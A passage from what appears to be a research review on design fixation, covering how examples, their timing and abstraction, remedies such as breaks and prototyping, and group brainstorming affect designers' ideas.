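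Neither kind of contest produced consistently better logos. The open contest had the higher average rating and the best logo in two pairs, and the blind contest had both in the other two. Across all the ratings, blind entries scored 0.08 points higher. This difference was only marginally significant, and it arose partly because better designers chose some of the blind contests.

The effect on quality depended on the designer. People who entered only once did better in open contests, where their logos tended to be better when the best rival logo they could see was better. Among people who entered repeatedly, those who had already done well improved more in blind contests. Strong designers may learn less from other people's logos, and their own work may suffer more if they make it similar.

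Among repeat entries in open contests, each extra point in the best rival's rating went with a rise of about 0.11 points in the next entry's rating. In blind contests, there was no such rise. This fits the idea that a good example passes on a working solution, since designers can borrow only from what they can see. But designers who see strong rivals may also decide not to submit their weaker logos, which would raise the average without anyone designing better.

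Openness may also benefit a contest's sponsor by attracting more entries. The open contests received 421 entries and the blind ones 244, mainly because more designers took part in the open ones. Wooten and Ulrich found a similar pattern in 44,582 other logo contests on 99Designs, where making a contest blind reduced participation about as much as cutting the prize by $83.

The blind contests had an advantage too, because the quality of their entries varied more once Wooten and Ulrich adjusted for differences between contests. A sponsor needs only one excellent logo, so a wide spread can be worth more than a high average. If ratings follow a bell curve and the entries are independent, the best of n entries will on average score:

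expected best = average + cₙ × standard deviation

The multiplier cₙ grows with the number of entries, from 0 for one entry to about 1.03 for four and 2.25 for 50. Suppose that seeing other entries raises the average score from 2.4 to 2.5 but lowers the standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.5. With a single entry, the expected score is 0.1 points higher in the open contest. With four entries each, the two contests are about equal. With 50 each, the expected best logo scores 3.75 in the blind contest and 3.62 in the open one, and the open contest would need about 100 entries to match the blind contest's 3.75.

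The trade-off may also depend on what designers see. De Freitas and colleagues describe a proposal to show designers AI-generated variants of a successful design that keep its core elements but change its visual details. Designers could then learn why the design works without being able to copy its exact appearance.

### What an average can hide

One objection to the meta-analysis is that a positive average could hide copied flaws. Suppose 30 of 43 studies used a sound example that raised quality by 0.4 points, and the other 13 used a faulty one that lowered it by 0.3. The average would still be a gain of about 0.2 points, although examples lowered quality in almost a third of the studies. The average also depends on which studies researchers happened to run.

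An overall quality rating can also hide flaws within a single design. A cup with a leaky mouthpiece may still score well because it is cheap and easy to hold. In a safety-critical product, one copied fault could matter more than several improvements.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the average to an example whose quality is unknown. It isn't evidence against the benefit of sound examples, because the experiments with planted faults tested only bad ones. Sio and colleagues emphasise using few and uncommon examples, but this doesn't ensure that the examples are sound, since an uncommon example can be just as faulty as a common one.

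Whether to show an example therefore depends on how likely it is to be sound and how much harm a copied fault would do. If a fault would do four times as much harm as a sound example would do good, the example is worth showing only if it is more than 80% likely to be sound. The peanut-sheller experiment suggested that designers may not be the best judges of this.

### When to show an example

Examples are most useful when the work has to meet a known standard. A new employee writing an accident report in the company's usual format gains little from inventing a new format, and a finished report shows the usual one more fully than written instructions can. Copying the layout is legitimate reuse because the writer does it deliberately and it serves the brief. In the logo contests, the standard was the target market's taste, and the visible star ratings gave newcomers some idea of it.

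The example also has to be good, so someone should check it against the brief before anyone else sees it. For the measuring cup, the checker would ask whether it can measure any amount and whether a blind cook can tell when it is about to overflow. The check should cover missing parts as well as visible faults.

The most impressive example is not always the best choice, though. *Impact of the quality and diversity of reference products on creative activities* found that, in online creative communities, reference works of extremely high quality were associated with lower-quality work by other members. Such works may be too hard to learn from, but the data are observational and cannot establish the cause.

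Finally, an example does less harm when variety matters little. Someone who needs one adequate bicycle rack by the end of the day can accept a narrow search if it leads to a rack that works. A company that asks 20 people for ideas in order to choose the best has more to lose, because it needs those ideas to differ. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reports that when people work separately and pool their ideas, adding more people to the group helps more if they have not seen examples first. The company could still collect everyone's own ideas before showing them an example, then use the example to improve the ideas it chooses.

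## How the number, variety, abstraction and timing of examples matter

Anyone who shows people examples has to choose how many, which ones, in what form and when. Researchers have varied each of these choices, usually one or two at a time. One of the better-supported findings is that common examples narrow people's ideas more than uncommon ones do. Results for several of the other choices conflict, often because the experiments used different tasks or measured different things.

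### One source of inspiration or two

The Delft experiment with the telescopic bicycle also tested whether a second source of inspiration broadens people's ideas. Vasconcelos, Cardoso and colleagues report it in *Inspiration and fixation* (2017), a separate paper from the review of 25 studies with the same main title. Besides the control group and the group that saw the bicycle, the experiment included two more groups of 15 students. One saw only a diagram and definition of a general principle, modularity (building something from separate parts that share a common interface). The other saw the bicycle at the start and the principle after 15 minutes.

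| Result | Control group | Principle | Example | Example, then principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 10.3 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Kinds of approach per person | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Share of ideas that were bicycles | 43% | 38% | 53% | 57% |
| Share of ideas that were modular | 18% | 20% | 13% | 28% |

Students who saw both sources explored significantly fewer kinds of approach than students who saw only one. They also had fewer ideas, although that difference could be due to chance. The bicycle and the principle suggest the same general solution, a product that adapts to its owner, so the principle may have reinforced the bicycle's influence. The principle also arrived halfway through, so its timing may have mattered as much as the number of sources.

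Seeing several examples doesn't always narrow people's ideas. In Perttula and Liikkanen's experiment, which was also small, students who saw four varied watering devices produced ideas in as many categories as the control group. Sio and colleagues' meta-analysis found better results with fewer examples, but the examples' similarity to each other may matter as well as their number.

### Features that the examples share

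The simple retrieval model suggests why people would copy a feature that all the examples share, such as the antennae on Smith and colleagues' creatures, more than a feature of just one example. Suppose someone drawing a creature has ten features in mind, each with a strength of 1, and every example that has a feature adds 1 to its strength. Three example creatures all have antennae, and each also has one feature of its own. The total strength is then 16:

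- antennae have a strength of 4, so they come to mind first 25% of the time
- each creature's own feature has a strength of 2, or 12.5%
- each of the other six features has a strength of 1, or about 6%

If the creatures each had two features and shared none, no feature would have more than a 12.5% chance of coming first. But the chance that the first feature comes from one of the examples would rise from 62.5% to 75%. Varied examples may therefore spread copying over more features without reducing it.

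People may also take a shared feature for a requirement. Seeing three example creatures that all have tails gives them more reason to think that animals on this planet have tails than seeing just one. A feature that appears in all three drawings is also harder to trace to any one of them, so people may mistake it for general knowledge. Smith and colleagues measured conformity only for shared features, so their results fit these explanations but don't show that people copy shared features more than unshared ones.

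Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating or Fixating*, compared varied and similar examples in a computer game. Their 182 players searched a grid of 10,000 squares for the highest hidden score and could uncover up to 60 squares. In each of two rounds, the game gave them the scores of ten squares as examples, widely spread in one round and bunched together in the other. The players' best scores averaged 92.7 out of 100 with varied examples and 91.5 with similar ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

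The layout of the examples had a larger effect. Best scores averaged 90.4 when the examples appeared in a list, 92.7 when they appeared on the grid itself, and 93.4 when players had to open a menu to see more than one. When the examples were similar, 34% of players with the list spent their first 30 moves searching only in small steps, compared with 18% for each of the other layouts. Seeing all ten examples had no obvious advantage, since the menu group did at least as well as the others even though 37 of its 61 players never opened the menu to see other examples. However, exploring the squares around an example is only loosely comparable to copying part of a design.

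### Common and distant examples

An example can be unfamiliar because few people have seen it or because it comes from a different field. Chan, Fu and colleagues separated these two properties in *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design* (2011). They asked 153 students, mostly final-year mechanical engineers, to design cheap, portable devices that collect energy from human movement in poor rural communities.

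All the students first worked for ten minutes without examples. Most then received two patents of one type and had ten minutes to study them and note any ideas, then ten more minutes to design. A control group of 24 worked throughout without patents.

| | Generates electricity (same field) | Has another purpose (different field) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Waterwheel generator, geothermal plant | Pendulum clock mechanism, vehicle detector |
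| Uncommon | Ocean-wave generator, freeway generator | Accelerometer, earthquake isolation floor |

Students who saw common patents had fewer ideas than the control group (by about 0.8 standard deviations) and covered less of the range of possible solutions (by about 1.0). Students who saw uncommon patents did not differ reliably from the control group on either measure. Their ideas were more novel than those of students who saw common patents, but not significantly more novel than the control group's.

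Patents from a different field led to 0.6 standard deviations more copying than patents from the same field. Students who saw the different-field patents had about one fewer idea, but their ideas were more novel. Only patents that were both uncommon and from a different field raised novelty above the control group's level, by 1.1 standard deviations.

The scoring may explain part of this gain. Chan and colleagues counted a solution as novel if it was rare in the first ten minutes, before anyone saw a patent. A student could therefore score well by borrowing an unusual mechanism from an earthquake isolation floor. Uncommon and distant patents didn't change the average quality of students' ideas or the quality of their best one, but both kinds made quality more variable. That can help someone who has many ideas to choose from, as in the logo contests.

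Dahl and Moreau (2002), in *The Influence and Value of Analogical Thinking during New Product Ideation*, also studied distance. They recorded industrial designers thinking aloud and ran two experiments. Originality depended on how much people used analogies, what type they used and whether they had seen outside examples. A University at Buffalo summary of the work recommends showing no examples when originality is the goal, or avoiding closely related ones if some are necessary.

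Evidence from longer projects favours closer sources. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, analysed 707 proposals on OpenIDEO, a website where people work on social and environmental problems such as electronic waste. Contributors cite the posts that inspired them, and an expert panel shortlists the most promising proposals. The researchers used software that identifies the topics in a text to estimate how far each source was from the problem. When the average distance of a proposal's sources was one unit greater (a little more than a standard deviation), the log-odds of reaching the shortlist were 0.40 lower. The odds were therefore about a third lower:

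e^(−0.40) ≈ 0.67

The true fall could plausibly be between 9% and 51%, but the direction was the same across all 12 problems. Contributors chose their own sources, though, so people who knew the subject well may have both cited closer work and written better proposals.

The patent and OpenIDEO results conflict less than they seem to, because the patent experiment measured novelty separately, while the OpenIDEO panel judged novelty and usefulness together. A distant source could make an idea rarer without making it more useful. Lack of time does not explain the OpenIDEO results, since contributors had weeks to develop their proposals.

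Experiments also disagree about how distant examples affect novelty. Chan, Dow and Schunn cite 2010 work by Wilson, Rosen and colleagues in which distant examples produced no more novelty than near ones, although near ones reduced variety. Fu and colleagues found in a 2013 experiment that distant examples led to less novel and lower-quality ideas than near ones, and they suggest that a moderate distance works best. Researchers draw the line between near and far in different places, so a "far" example in one experiment could be a moderate one in another. Many of the experiments had 12 or fewer people in each group, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

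### A principle or a finished design

A stated principle might help people without giving them a product to copy. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the Delft students who read about modularity to have more ideas, and more varied ones, than those who saw the bicycle. The modularity group averaged higher on both measures, but the differences were not significant. Neither the principle nor the bicycle, shown alone, clearly led students to produce more ideas like it. The students who read about modularity produced about the same share of modular ideas as the control group.

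The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstraction, because the principle was about swappable parts and the bicycle had extending ones. *Inspiration and fixation* proposes adding a modular bicycle and an abstract diagram of adjustability to separate the effects of abstraction and content. The experiment cannot show which source led to better ideas, because the two raters barely agreed on the quality of the ideas (a kappa of 0.06) and the researchers dropped that score.

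Abstract prompts did better when people first used them to think of analogies. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Ideation Using Analogies*, participants used abstract or concrete prompts to come up with analogies for a simple marketing task, then turned the analogies into ideas. Abstract prompts led to more distant analogies, which led to more good ideas. The Delft students did not have this intermediate step, which may be why the principle helped them less.

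### Pictures, text and physical models

In Cardoso and Badke-Schaub's experiment with the high bookshelf, eight more students read a description of the hand-held grabber instead of seeing a picture of it. Hand tools made up about 24% of their ideas, close to the control group's share and well below the share among students who saw the picture. The grabber's worst feature was its thick fingers, which would not fit between tightly packed books. Students who saw the picture drew 15 devices that clamped books this way (16% of their ideas), while the text group and the control group drew five each (6% and 9%).

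The patent experiment found the reverse. Students who received a patent's written summary copied more than those who received its main drawing, by 0.6 standard deviations, and had about two fewer ideas. The form of the example made no reliable difference to novelty or to how much quality varied.

The results likely conflict because students studied the examples more closely in one experiment than in the other. Several students in the bookshelf experiment said they had ignored the text or found it hard to follow, and one skipped it to avoid being influenced. The students with patents were given ten minutes just to study them. A picture of a grabber is also easy to understand at a glance, but a patent drawing may mean little without an explanation. People may therefore copy most from whichever form they understand best, although neither experiment tested this directly.

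There is less evidence about whether prototypes cause more fixation than sketches. According to *Inspiration and fixation*, earlier experiments found that both two-dimensional and three-dimensional examples increased copying or reduced the number and variety of ideas. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that designers with detailed prototypes around them recall fewer analogies from distant fields. A prototype could also have an advantage over a sketch, because handling a leaky cup can reveal the leak.

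### Before the task, on a schedule or when stuck

The best time for an example may depend on how closely it relates to the problem. Tseng, Moss and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Blocks in Conceptual Design* (2008). Information very similar to the problem influenced people's designs even if they saw it before starting, but distantly related information did so only if they saw it during a break, after starting work. According to Chan, Dow and Schunn's summary of the journal version, distant information seen after work had begun led to more functionally distinct ideas than near information or none, but near and distant information led to similarly novel ideas.

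Tseng and colleagues explain this with open goals, which are problems a person has started but not solved. An open goal stays active in memory and makes people more likely to notice something relevant to it. *Design ideas and impasses* cites earlier studies in which designers who came across new information switched to the unsolved part of the problem that it fitted. Before the task, people have no open goal, so they are less likely to notice that a clock mechanism is relevant.

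In *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) asked 81 participants to draw animals for an Earth-like planet and showed them examples early, late or repeatedly. Examples increased conformity whenever people saw them, but those who saw them early or repeatedly did more creative work than those who saw them late. Early examples may have helped because they left more time to use them. The experiment showed examples at set times, so it did not test the effect of seeing them at the moment of getting stuck.

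Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas* (2015). Online workers had 15 minutes to think of products that could use a fabric display, an imaginary technology that shows pictures on cloth. All but the control group saw examples in sets of three. Other workers rated the ideas, and the table shows novelty in standard deviations above or below a rater's average.

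| When examples appeared | People | Ideas per person | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (control group) | 25 | 10.9 | −0.18 |
| At the start and every three minutes | 25 | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| After 30 seconds without typing | 28 | 13.8 | −0.01 |
| On request | 19 | 10.9 | 0.18 |

People who saw examples when they paused had significantly more ideas than people who saw them on a schedule. No other difference in the number of ideas was significant, so the experiment does not establish that scheduled examples are worse than none. People who requested examples had ideas that were more novel than those of the control group and of people who saw examples after a pause, but not significantly more novel than those of people who saw them on a schedule. Ratings of how useful and practical the ideas were did not differ reliably between the groups.

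Requesting examples also went with more copying. Siangliulue and colleagues checked the ideas that people typed just after seeing new examples. People who had requested the examples borrowed from them in 84% of cases, compared with 53% for people who saw them after a pause. Only four of the 145 ideas checked were near-identical copies. Of the 19 people who could request examples, 15 said they did so when they ran out of ideas, which suggests that knowing you are stuck may help.

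However, the researchers left out seven people who had requested examples only once or never, and did not screen the other groups for interest in a similar way. The people who remained may have been more motivated, which could account for some of the novelty.

Industrial case studies also suggest that new stimuli help once the first ideas run out. *Creative stimulation in conceptual design* (2008) reports that the number of ideas that later became part of a chosen concept fell sharply after the first 20 minutes. Useful ideas became more frequent when participants received new stimuli, though case studies cannot show what would have happened without the stimuli.

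The table summarises the effect of changing each setting. Quality means how well ideas meet the brief, so novelty and variety are in a separate column.

| Change | Copying | Quality | Novelty, variety or number | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources instead of one | Possibly more | Unknown | Fewer kinds of idea | Weak: one small experiment, with the second source shown late |
| Varied examples instead of similar ones | Probably spread over more features | Slightly better scores in a game | Unknown for design | Weak for design tasks |
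| Uncommon examples instead of common ones | No clear change | Same average, more variable | More novelty, a wider search and more ideas | Moderate: one fairly large experiment and the meta-analysis |
| Different field instead of same field | More in one experiment | No change in average in one experiment, lower in another and on OpenIDEO | Higher, equal or lower novelty | Conflicting |
| Principle instead of finished design | No clear change | Unknown | No clear change | Weak: one small experiment that also varied content |
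| Picture instead of text | More in one experiment, less in another | No clear change | No clear change in novelty | Conflicting |
| Prototype instead of sketch | Occurs with both | Unknown | Possibly fewer distant analogies | Weak: no direct comparison |
| Distant example during a break instead of before the task | More influence on designs | Unknown | More kinds of idea | Moderate: direct test and a plausible mechanism |
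| Early examples instead of late ones | Occurs with both | Unknown | More creative drawings | Weak: one experiment |
| On request instead of after a pause | More | No clear change | More novelty | Weak: one experiment with uneven exclusions |
| After a pause instead of on a schedule | Unknown | No clear change | More ideas, no clear change in novelty | Weak: one experiment |

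## Methods for reducing fixation

Researchers have looked for ways to reduce fixation in designers who have already seen a bad example or become stuck on an idea of their own, because choosing better examples does not help them. They call this defixation. Instructions not to copy an example seem to work best when they name its fault. Other methods are meant to make people more alert to fixation, change how they see the problem, give them time away from it, or let them test their ideas.

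### Teaching people about fixation

Howard and colleagues tested whether a lecture reduces fixation. Twelve teams of four master's students spent 20 minutes on each of the measuring cup, coffee cup and bicycle rack problems, each presented with its faulty example. They worked on the first problem before hearing anything about fixation. Before the second, they attended a lecture on how the brain makes associations and how these can trap a designer. Before the third, they learned a creativity technique. The teams took the problems in different orders, so each problem came up in every session.

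| Example features per design | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the lecture and the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All three problems | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Copying fell on all three problems after the lecture. Howard and colleagues report that the overall fall was significant (p = 0.025), but the evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Eight of the 12 teams copied less per design after the lecture, while three copied more, and a paired test on each team's rate, using the published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09. Every team heard the lecture, so practice on the first problem could also explain some of the improvement. The students counted the copied features in their own designs after learning the purpose of the lecture.

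People may accept that fixation is common and still not expect it to happen to them. In *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*, Neroni and Crilly (2020) therefore compared telling people about fixation with showing them their own fixation. They took the idea from research on misleading adverts, in which people became more resistant only after seeing evidence that an advert had fooled them.

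Neroni and Crilly recruited 168 students online and analysed the 109 who completed the tasks properly. One group solved water-jar problems like Luchins's, then found out whether they had missed an easier solution to the last one. A second group read about fixation and the water-jar task, and had to pass a quiz on it. The control group did arithmetic with the jars. Everyone then traced paths of words through grids of letters, using as few letters as they could. The first six grids had only a ten-letter path, but the seventh also had a six-letter one.

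On the seventh grid, 72% of the people who had seen their own fixation still took the long path, compared with 94% of those who had only read about fixation and 92% of the control group. Ten people avoided the long path in the first group, two in the second and three in the third. On a final grid that only the short path could solve, failure rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

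The first group may also have simply learned to expect a shortcut, rather than learning that they were vulnerable to fixation. They had just done a task in which a shortcut appeared after a run of similar problems. Researchers could test this explanation by giving another group the same water-jar problems without telling them what they had missed.

Reading about fixation made no difference in this experiment, which seems to conflict with the benefit of the Danish lecture. The difference may be that the lecture ended with three puzzles, which the students tried before hearing the answers. Some of them may have caught themselves fixating.

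Pedret and Shu (2019), in *Informing Design Defixation Using Interventions for Psychiatric Disorders*, suggest that timing helps explain why the lecture helped students even though knowledge of fixation had not protected the engineering academics in the peanut-sheller experiment. The students had heard about fixation just before they designed, while nobody had told the academics to watch for it. But Neroni and Crilly's readers also got a reminder just before the letter grids and did not benefit, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

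### Changing how people see the problem

One method for reducing fixation is to describe the function a design must serve instead of naming an object. A request for a measuring cup brings cups to mind, but someone asked for a way to let a blind cook know how much liquid they have poured might think of a pump that gives a fixed dose per press or a scale that speaks. In the peanut-sheller experiment, the academics who received a list of functions and analogies showed less fixation, but the difference was not significant.

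Pedret and Shu point out that people who do not realise they are fixated have no reason to restate the problem. They propose borrowing Socratic questioning from cognitive therapy, in which a therapist's questions lead a patient to examine a harmful belief. The patient identifies the belief, tracks when it occurs, evaluates the evidence for it, thinks of alternatives and then reconsiders it.

The design equivalent of a harmful belief is an unnecessary requirement that the designer has added to the brief. For example, a designer might assume that a measuring cup must have marks on its side. A colleague could ask which line of the brief requires marks, and how else the cook could know when to stop pouring. Such questions seem a sensible way to expose a hidden assumption, but the argument for them rests on their success in therapy, not on a design experiment.

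Sorting ideas into categories can also show where a search has narrowed. Howard and colleagues describe a method from concept-knowledge theory, which maps design as a series of choices that each make a concept more specific. For a shopping cart, routine choices include using three or four wheels and adding an advertising panel to a three-wheeled cart. A display panel that the supermarket does not supply is an original choice. According to the theory, a designer who sees only routine choices on the map should look for an original one.

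Analogies take people further from the problem, but they don't always reduce copying. Howard and colleagues chose their creativity technique, the Bad Ideas method, because it relies on analogies. Students think of terrible ideas, ask what makes them bad, and look for something else in which the same feature is good. They use that comparison to turn the bad idea into a good one. Teams using this technique copied 0.70 features per design, up from 0.54 after the lecture alone, and produced 80 designs in total, down from 89. Tiredness could explain both changes, because the technique always came last.

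Other researchers have used prompts to push people towards particular kinds of change. Design Heuristics is a set of 77 cards with prompts such as "flatten" or "reduce material", which its developers derived from studies of designers. In *Overcoming Design Fixation in Idea Generation*, beginning engineering students brainstormed first and then continued with the cards. Judges rated the later ideas as more creative and less like the students' initial ideas. However, the students always used the cards second, after they had used up some of their obvious ideas, so they might have moved away from their initial ideas without the cards.

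*Investigating how design concepts evolve in engineering students* followed 12 first-year students in three design teams through a whole project. The cards helped the students produce more ideas, but the students remained attached to particular concepts throughout. Prompts may therefore affect how many ideas designers produce more than which idea they choose.

### Taking a break

Setting a problem aside and returning to it later is called incubation. If memory blocking causes fixation, a break should help by letting the example fade. In the earlier retrieval model, seeing a picture of one idea reduced the chance of thinking of any other given idea to 49% over five attempts. If a break halved the pictured idea's strength, that chance would rise to 60%.

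Incubation, or taking a break from a problem, has more experimental support than any other remedy here, though mostly from outside design. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that breaks helped. The benefit was larger for tasks that have many possible answers, as design tasks do, than for word or picture puzzles with one solution. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem longer before the break, and smaller when they did something mentally demanding during it. For word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest.

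People may also need a complete break from the problem. In experiments with three-word puzzles, Kohn and Smith (2009) found that a break helped people who had seen misleading clues, but only if the unsolved puzzle was out of sight.

Results for design are less consistent. Pedret and Shu cite several works in which time spent on another task reduced fixation. But in one experiment, a short break halfway through sketching did not help industrial design students who had seen a picture or description of a solution. The students may not have been stuck when the break came, or the break may have been too short for the example to fade from memory. Pedret and Shu recommend taking a break early in conceptual design, but only after reaching an impasse, and they warn that regular interruptions can reduce the number of ideas.

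### Building and testing

Building a cup and filling it with water exposes leaks that a drawing can hide. The chess players rejected blunders more readily than merely good moves, so testing should help most when an idea clearly fails.

Some researchers have worried that building physical models makes fixation worse, because people become reluctant to abandon a model they have spent time and effort on. *Physical Models in Idea Generation* tested this by having people sketch, sketch under constraints, build, or build and test. The researchers found no evidence of fixation, and physical models led to a higher share of workable ideas. Quick, cheap models can therefore improve ideas without necessarily narrowing their range. The experiment does not show that building helps people who are already fixated, because the participants showed no sign of fixation.

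There is some evidence from puzzles that handling real objects reduces fixation. In 2011, Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues found that people who worked on problems like Luchins's in this way relied less on the practised method and solved more of the problems.

Having to deliver a prototype at the end of a project may have the opposite effect. In *Analysing influences on design space exploration*, Yamashita, Zorn and colleagues (2025) followed eight master's students who designed Bluetooth speakers in two teams. The students chose a concept in a 90-minute workshop and then had twelve weeks to develop it and build a full-scale paper model, which counted towards their grade. Yamashita and colleagues concluded that having to build a prototype limited the students' exploration. However, there were only two teams and both had to build a model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the prototype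 from that of the grade or the deadline.

The two findings are compatible. A rough model made in ten minutes is easy to throw away, while a student who must submit a finished model has good reason to choose a design they can build and stay with it.

### Starting with your own idea

The study by Leahy and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption that a person who has seen no example is free to explore. Teachers and managers sometimes rely on this assumption when they advise people to think for themselves before looking at existing solutions.

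*When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (University of Michigan, 2020) describes a study in which about 120 students designed either a spill-proof coffee cup or a bicycle rack for a car. Half started from an example and half from a design of their own. The researchers compared the ideas each student had in the next 30 minutes with the student's starting point.

Students who began with their own design produced more ideas than those given an example, but their ideas were closer to that first design than the other students' ideas were to the example. Both groups then worked for another 30 minutes with the Design Heuristics cards and showed less fixation. As in the earlier study of the cards, some of that change could have occurred because the students had run out of obvious ideas.

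The result weakens the advice to think before looking at examples, because a designer who avoids an example may fixate on something else. Shanna Daly, one of the researchers, suggests that an outside example may even prompt people to search for new ideas. They may find it easier to see someone else's design as one option among many.

However, one person's drawings tend to resemble each other because they come from the same knowledge, habits and drawing style, so similarity to your own first design means something slightly different from similarity to a stranger's. The invented figures below show how this could affect the comparison.

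| Invented data | Own first design | Provided example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity expected without fixation | 45% | 20% |
| Similarity observed | 60% | 40% |
| Excess similarity | 15 points | 20 points |

The observed similarity is higher for people's own designs, but the excess over the expected similarity is higher for the example. Researchers could measure the expected similarity for the example by comparing it with ideas from people who had never seen it. For people's own designs, they could compare ideas that the same person drew for the same problem at widely separated times.

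The published comparison also leaves out any fixation that students in the example group developed on their own later ideas. The study did not include students who drew a design before seeing the example, so it cannot show whether having your own idea protects you from copying an example's flaws, which is one of the main reasons for the advice.

Other studies support the finding that people's own ideas are harder to abandon. In *Whose ideas are most fixating, your own or other people's*, engineering students either solved five computer-based structural design tasks or watched someone else solve them. On the next five tasks, students who had solved the first five themselves stuck with the earlier solutions more often than those who had watched. Drawing style is unlikely to explain the difference, but practice might, because people who solve a problem get more of it than people who watch. Yamashita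 and colleagues cite 2023 research by Jia and colleagues that also found more fixation on self-generated ideas.

Thinking first may still make sense for a team that will pool its ideas. Someone working alone might do better to draw two or three dissimilar designs before developing any of them, though none of these studies tested that.

### Reflecting on past projects

For *Fixation and creativity in concept development*, Crilly (2015) interviewed 13 professional designers about how they deal with fixation. They said that recognising episodes of fixation and thinking about them afterwards helped them guard against new ones. They associated experience of varied solutions with less fixation, but experience of failed designs with more. A designer whose unusual idea once failed may prefer familiar solutions afterwards.

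Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box* describes the designers as working in innovation consultancies and calls reflection the most effective guard against fixation. Interviews cannot establish that, because designers can describe only the episodes they noticed. Neroni and Crilly designed their experiment partly to speed up learning from one's own fixation. Its result gives the designers' view some support, but the participants solved puzzles minutes after seeing their own fixation, whereas a designer would need to apply the lesson months later to a different kind of problem.

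Reflection may be easier when people know which signs of fixation to look for. *Uncovering early indicators of fixation* (2019) identifies four kinds of response that suggest someone is fixated on a concept: "band-aids", "already-in-there", "question-not-relevant" and "it's-not-possible". A teacher reviewing a student's coffee cup design could ask what happens when the cup tips over, and note whether the student reconsiders the lid, adds a small patch or dismisses the question. One patch or dismissal is weak evidence of fixation, since some questions are irrelevant, but several in a row would be a good reason to look at another concept.

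### Matching the remedy to the source

Fixation can come from something a person has just seen or from what they already know. A recent example may fade from memory during a break, but a break won't make an engineer's favourite mechanism less familiar. Questions and reflection work better for both kinds of fixation because they can expose an assumption from either source. A person's own first idea involves both sources, since it is recent but grew out of long experience.

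| Remedy | Where it should help most | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture or text about fixation | Either source, if people then check their work | Conflicting: copying fell among 12 teams, but reading did not help with puzzles |
| Showing people their own fixation | Practised methods | Weak for design: one experiment with puzzles |
| Restating or questioning the problem | Assumptions that people bring to the brief | Weak: suggestive results from one small experiment, and the questioning method is a proposal |
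| Design Heuristics cards | Either source, when people need more ideas | Repeated results in the same direction, but the cards always followed unaided work |
| Break | A recent example | Repeated for puzzles and other creative tasks, conflicting for design |
| Quick physical model | Ideas with flaws that show up in use | Moderate for producing ideas that work, weak for reducing fixation |
| Starting with your own idea | A particular example that people should not copy | Several studies found more fixation on people's own ideas |
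| Reflecting on past projects | A designer's own habits | Weak: interviews |

Reducing fixation also does not guarantee a better design. Someone solving a puzzle with one answer has to abandon a wrong method to succeed, but a designer can also do well by refining a first idea. The main results for the lecture and the cards concern copying and similarity, so they do not show whether people who moved away from the example made designs that worked better. Of the remedies here that were tested on design problems, physical models have the most direct evidence of improving how well designs work.

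## Convergence of ideas in groups

A designer who never looks at existing products can still get an example solution from a colleague. If someone in a meeting suggests a cup with a screw lid, the next few suggestions might also be about lids. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, build on each other's suggestions and hold back criticism.

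### Real groups and nominal groups

Researchers test this claim by comparing a real group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working alone. They pool the nominal group's ideas and count each repeated idea only once.

Suppose four people work alone on the spill-proof cup and list six ideas each. Nine of the 24 ideas are duplicates, so the nominal group has 15 different ideas. A real group of four comes up with 11. Its members may feel the meeting went well, because each would have had only six ideas alone, but the group has done worse than the same four people working separately.

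Real groups usually produce fewer ideas than nominal groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments, and nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference. In the first of the 22, from 1958, nominal groups of four produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups.

### Waiting, judgment and effort

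Fixation is only one possible reason for this loss. People in a meeting also have to wait their turn to speak, may worry about what others will think, and may leave the work to someone else. Diehl and Stroebe tested these other explanations in four experiments.

Reduced effort explained little of the gap between real and nominal groups. Even when the researchers told people that they would assess each person's ideas individually, real groups of four averaged 32 ideas, compared with 84 for nominal groups. Fear of judgment greatly reduced the number of ideas from people working alone. Those who expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with 47 for those who did not. But adding this fear did not significantly narrow the gap between real and nominal groups, so it probably wasn't the main cause either.

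In the last experiment, 60 students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms where lights showed when another group member was talking, and they could speak only when nobody else was.

| Condition | Had to wait to speak | Heard others' ideas | Ideas per four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms with lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
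| Separate rooms with lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone | No | No | 106 |

People who had to wait to speak produced about half as many ideas, even when they heard nothing from the others. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this research, also identifies waiting as the major cause of the loss.

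However, the experiment provides little evidence about fixation. It had only three groups in each condition, and the researchers counted ideas but not kinds of idea. They also did not test people who could hear others' ideas without having to wait.

### Collaborative fixation

People who type their ideas into a shared chat can see what others suggest and still contribute at any time. Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith used this method in 2011 to study what they called collaborative fixation. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes their three experiments, in which undergraduates had 20 minutes to list ways of improving Texas A&M University.

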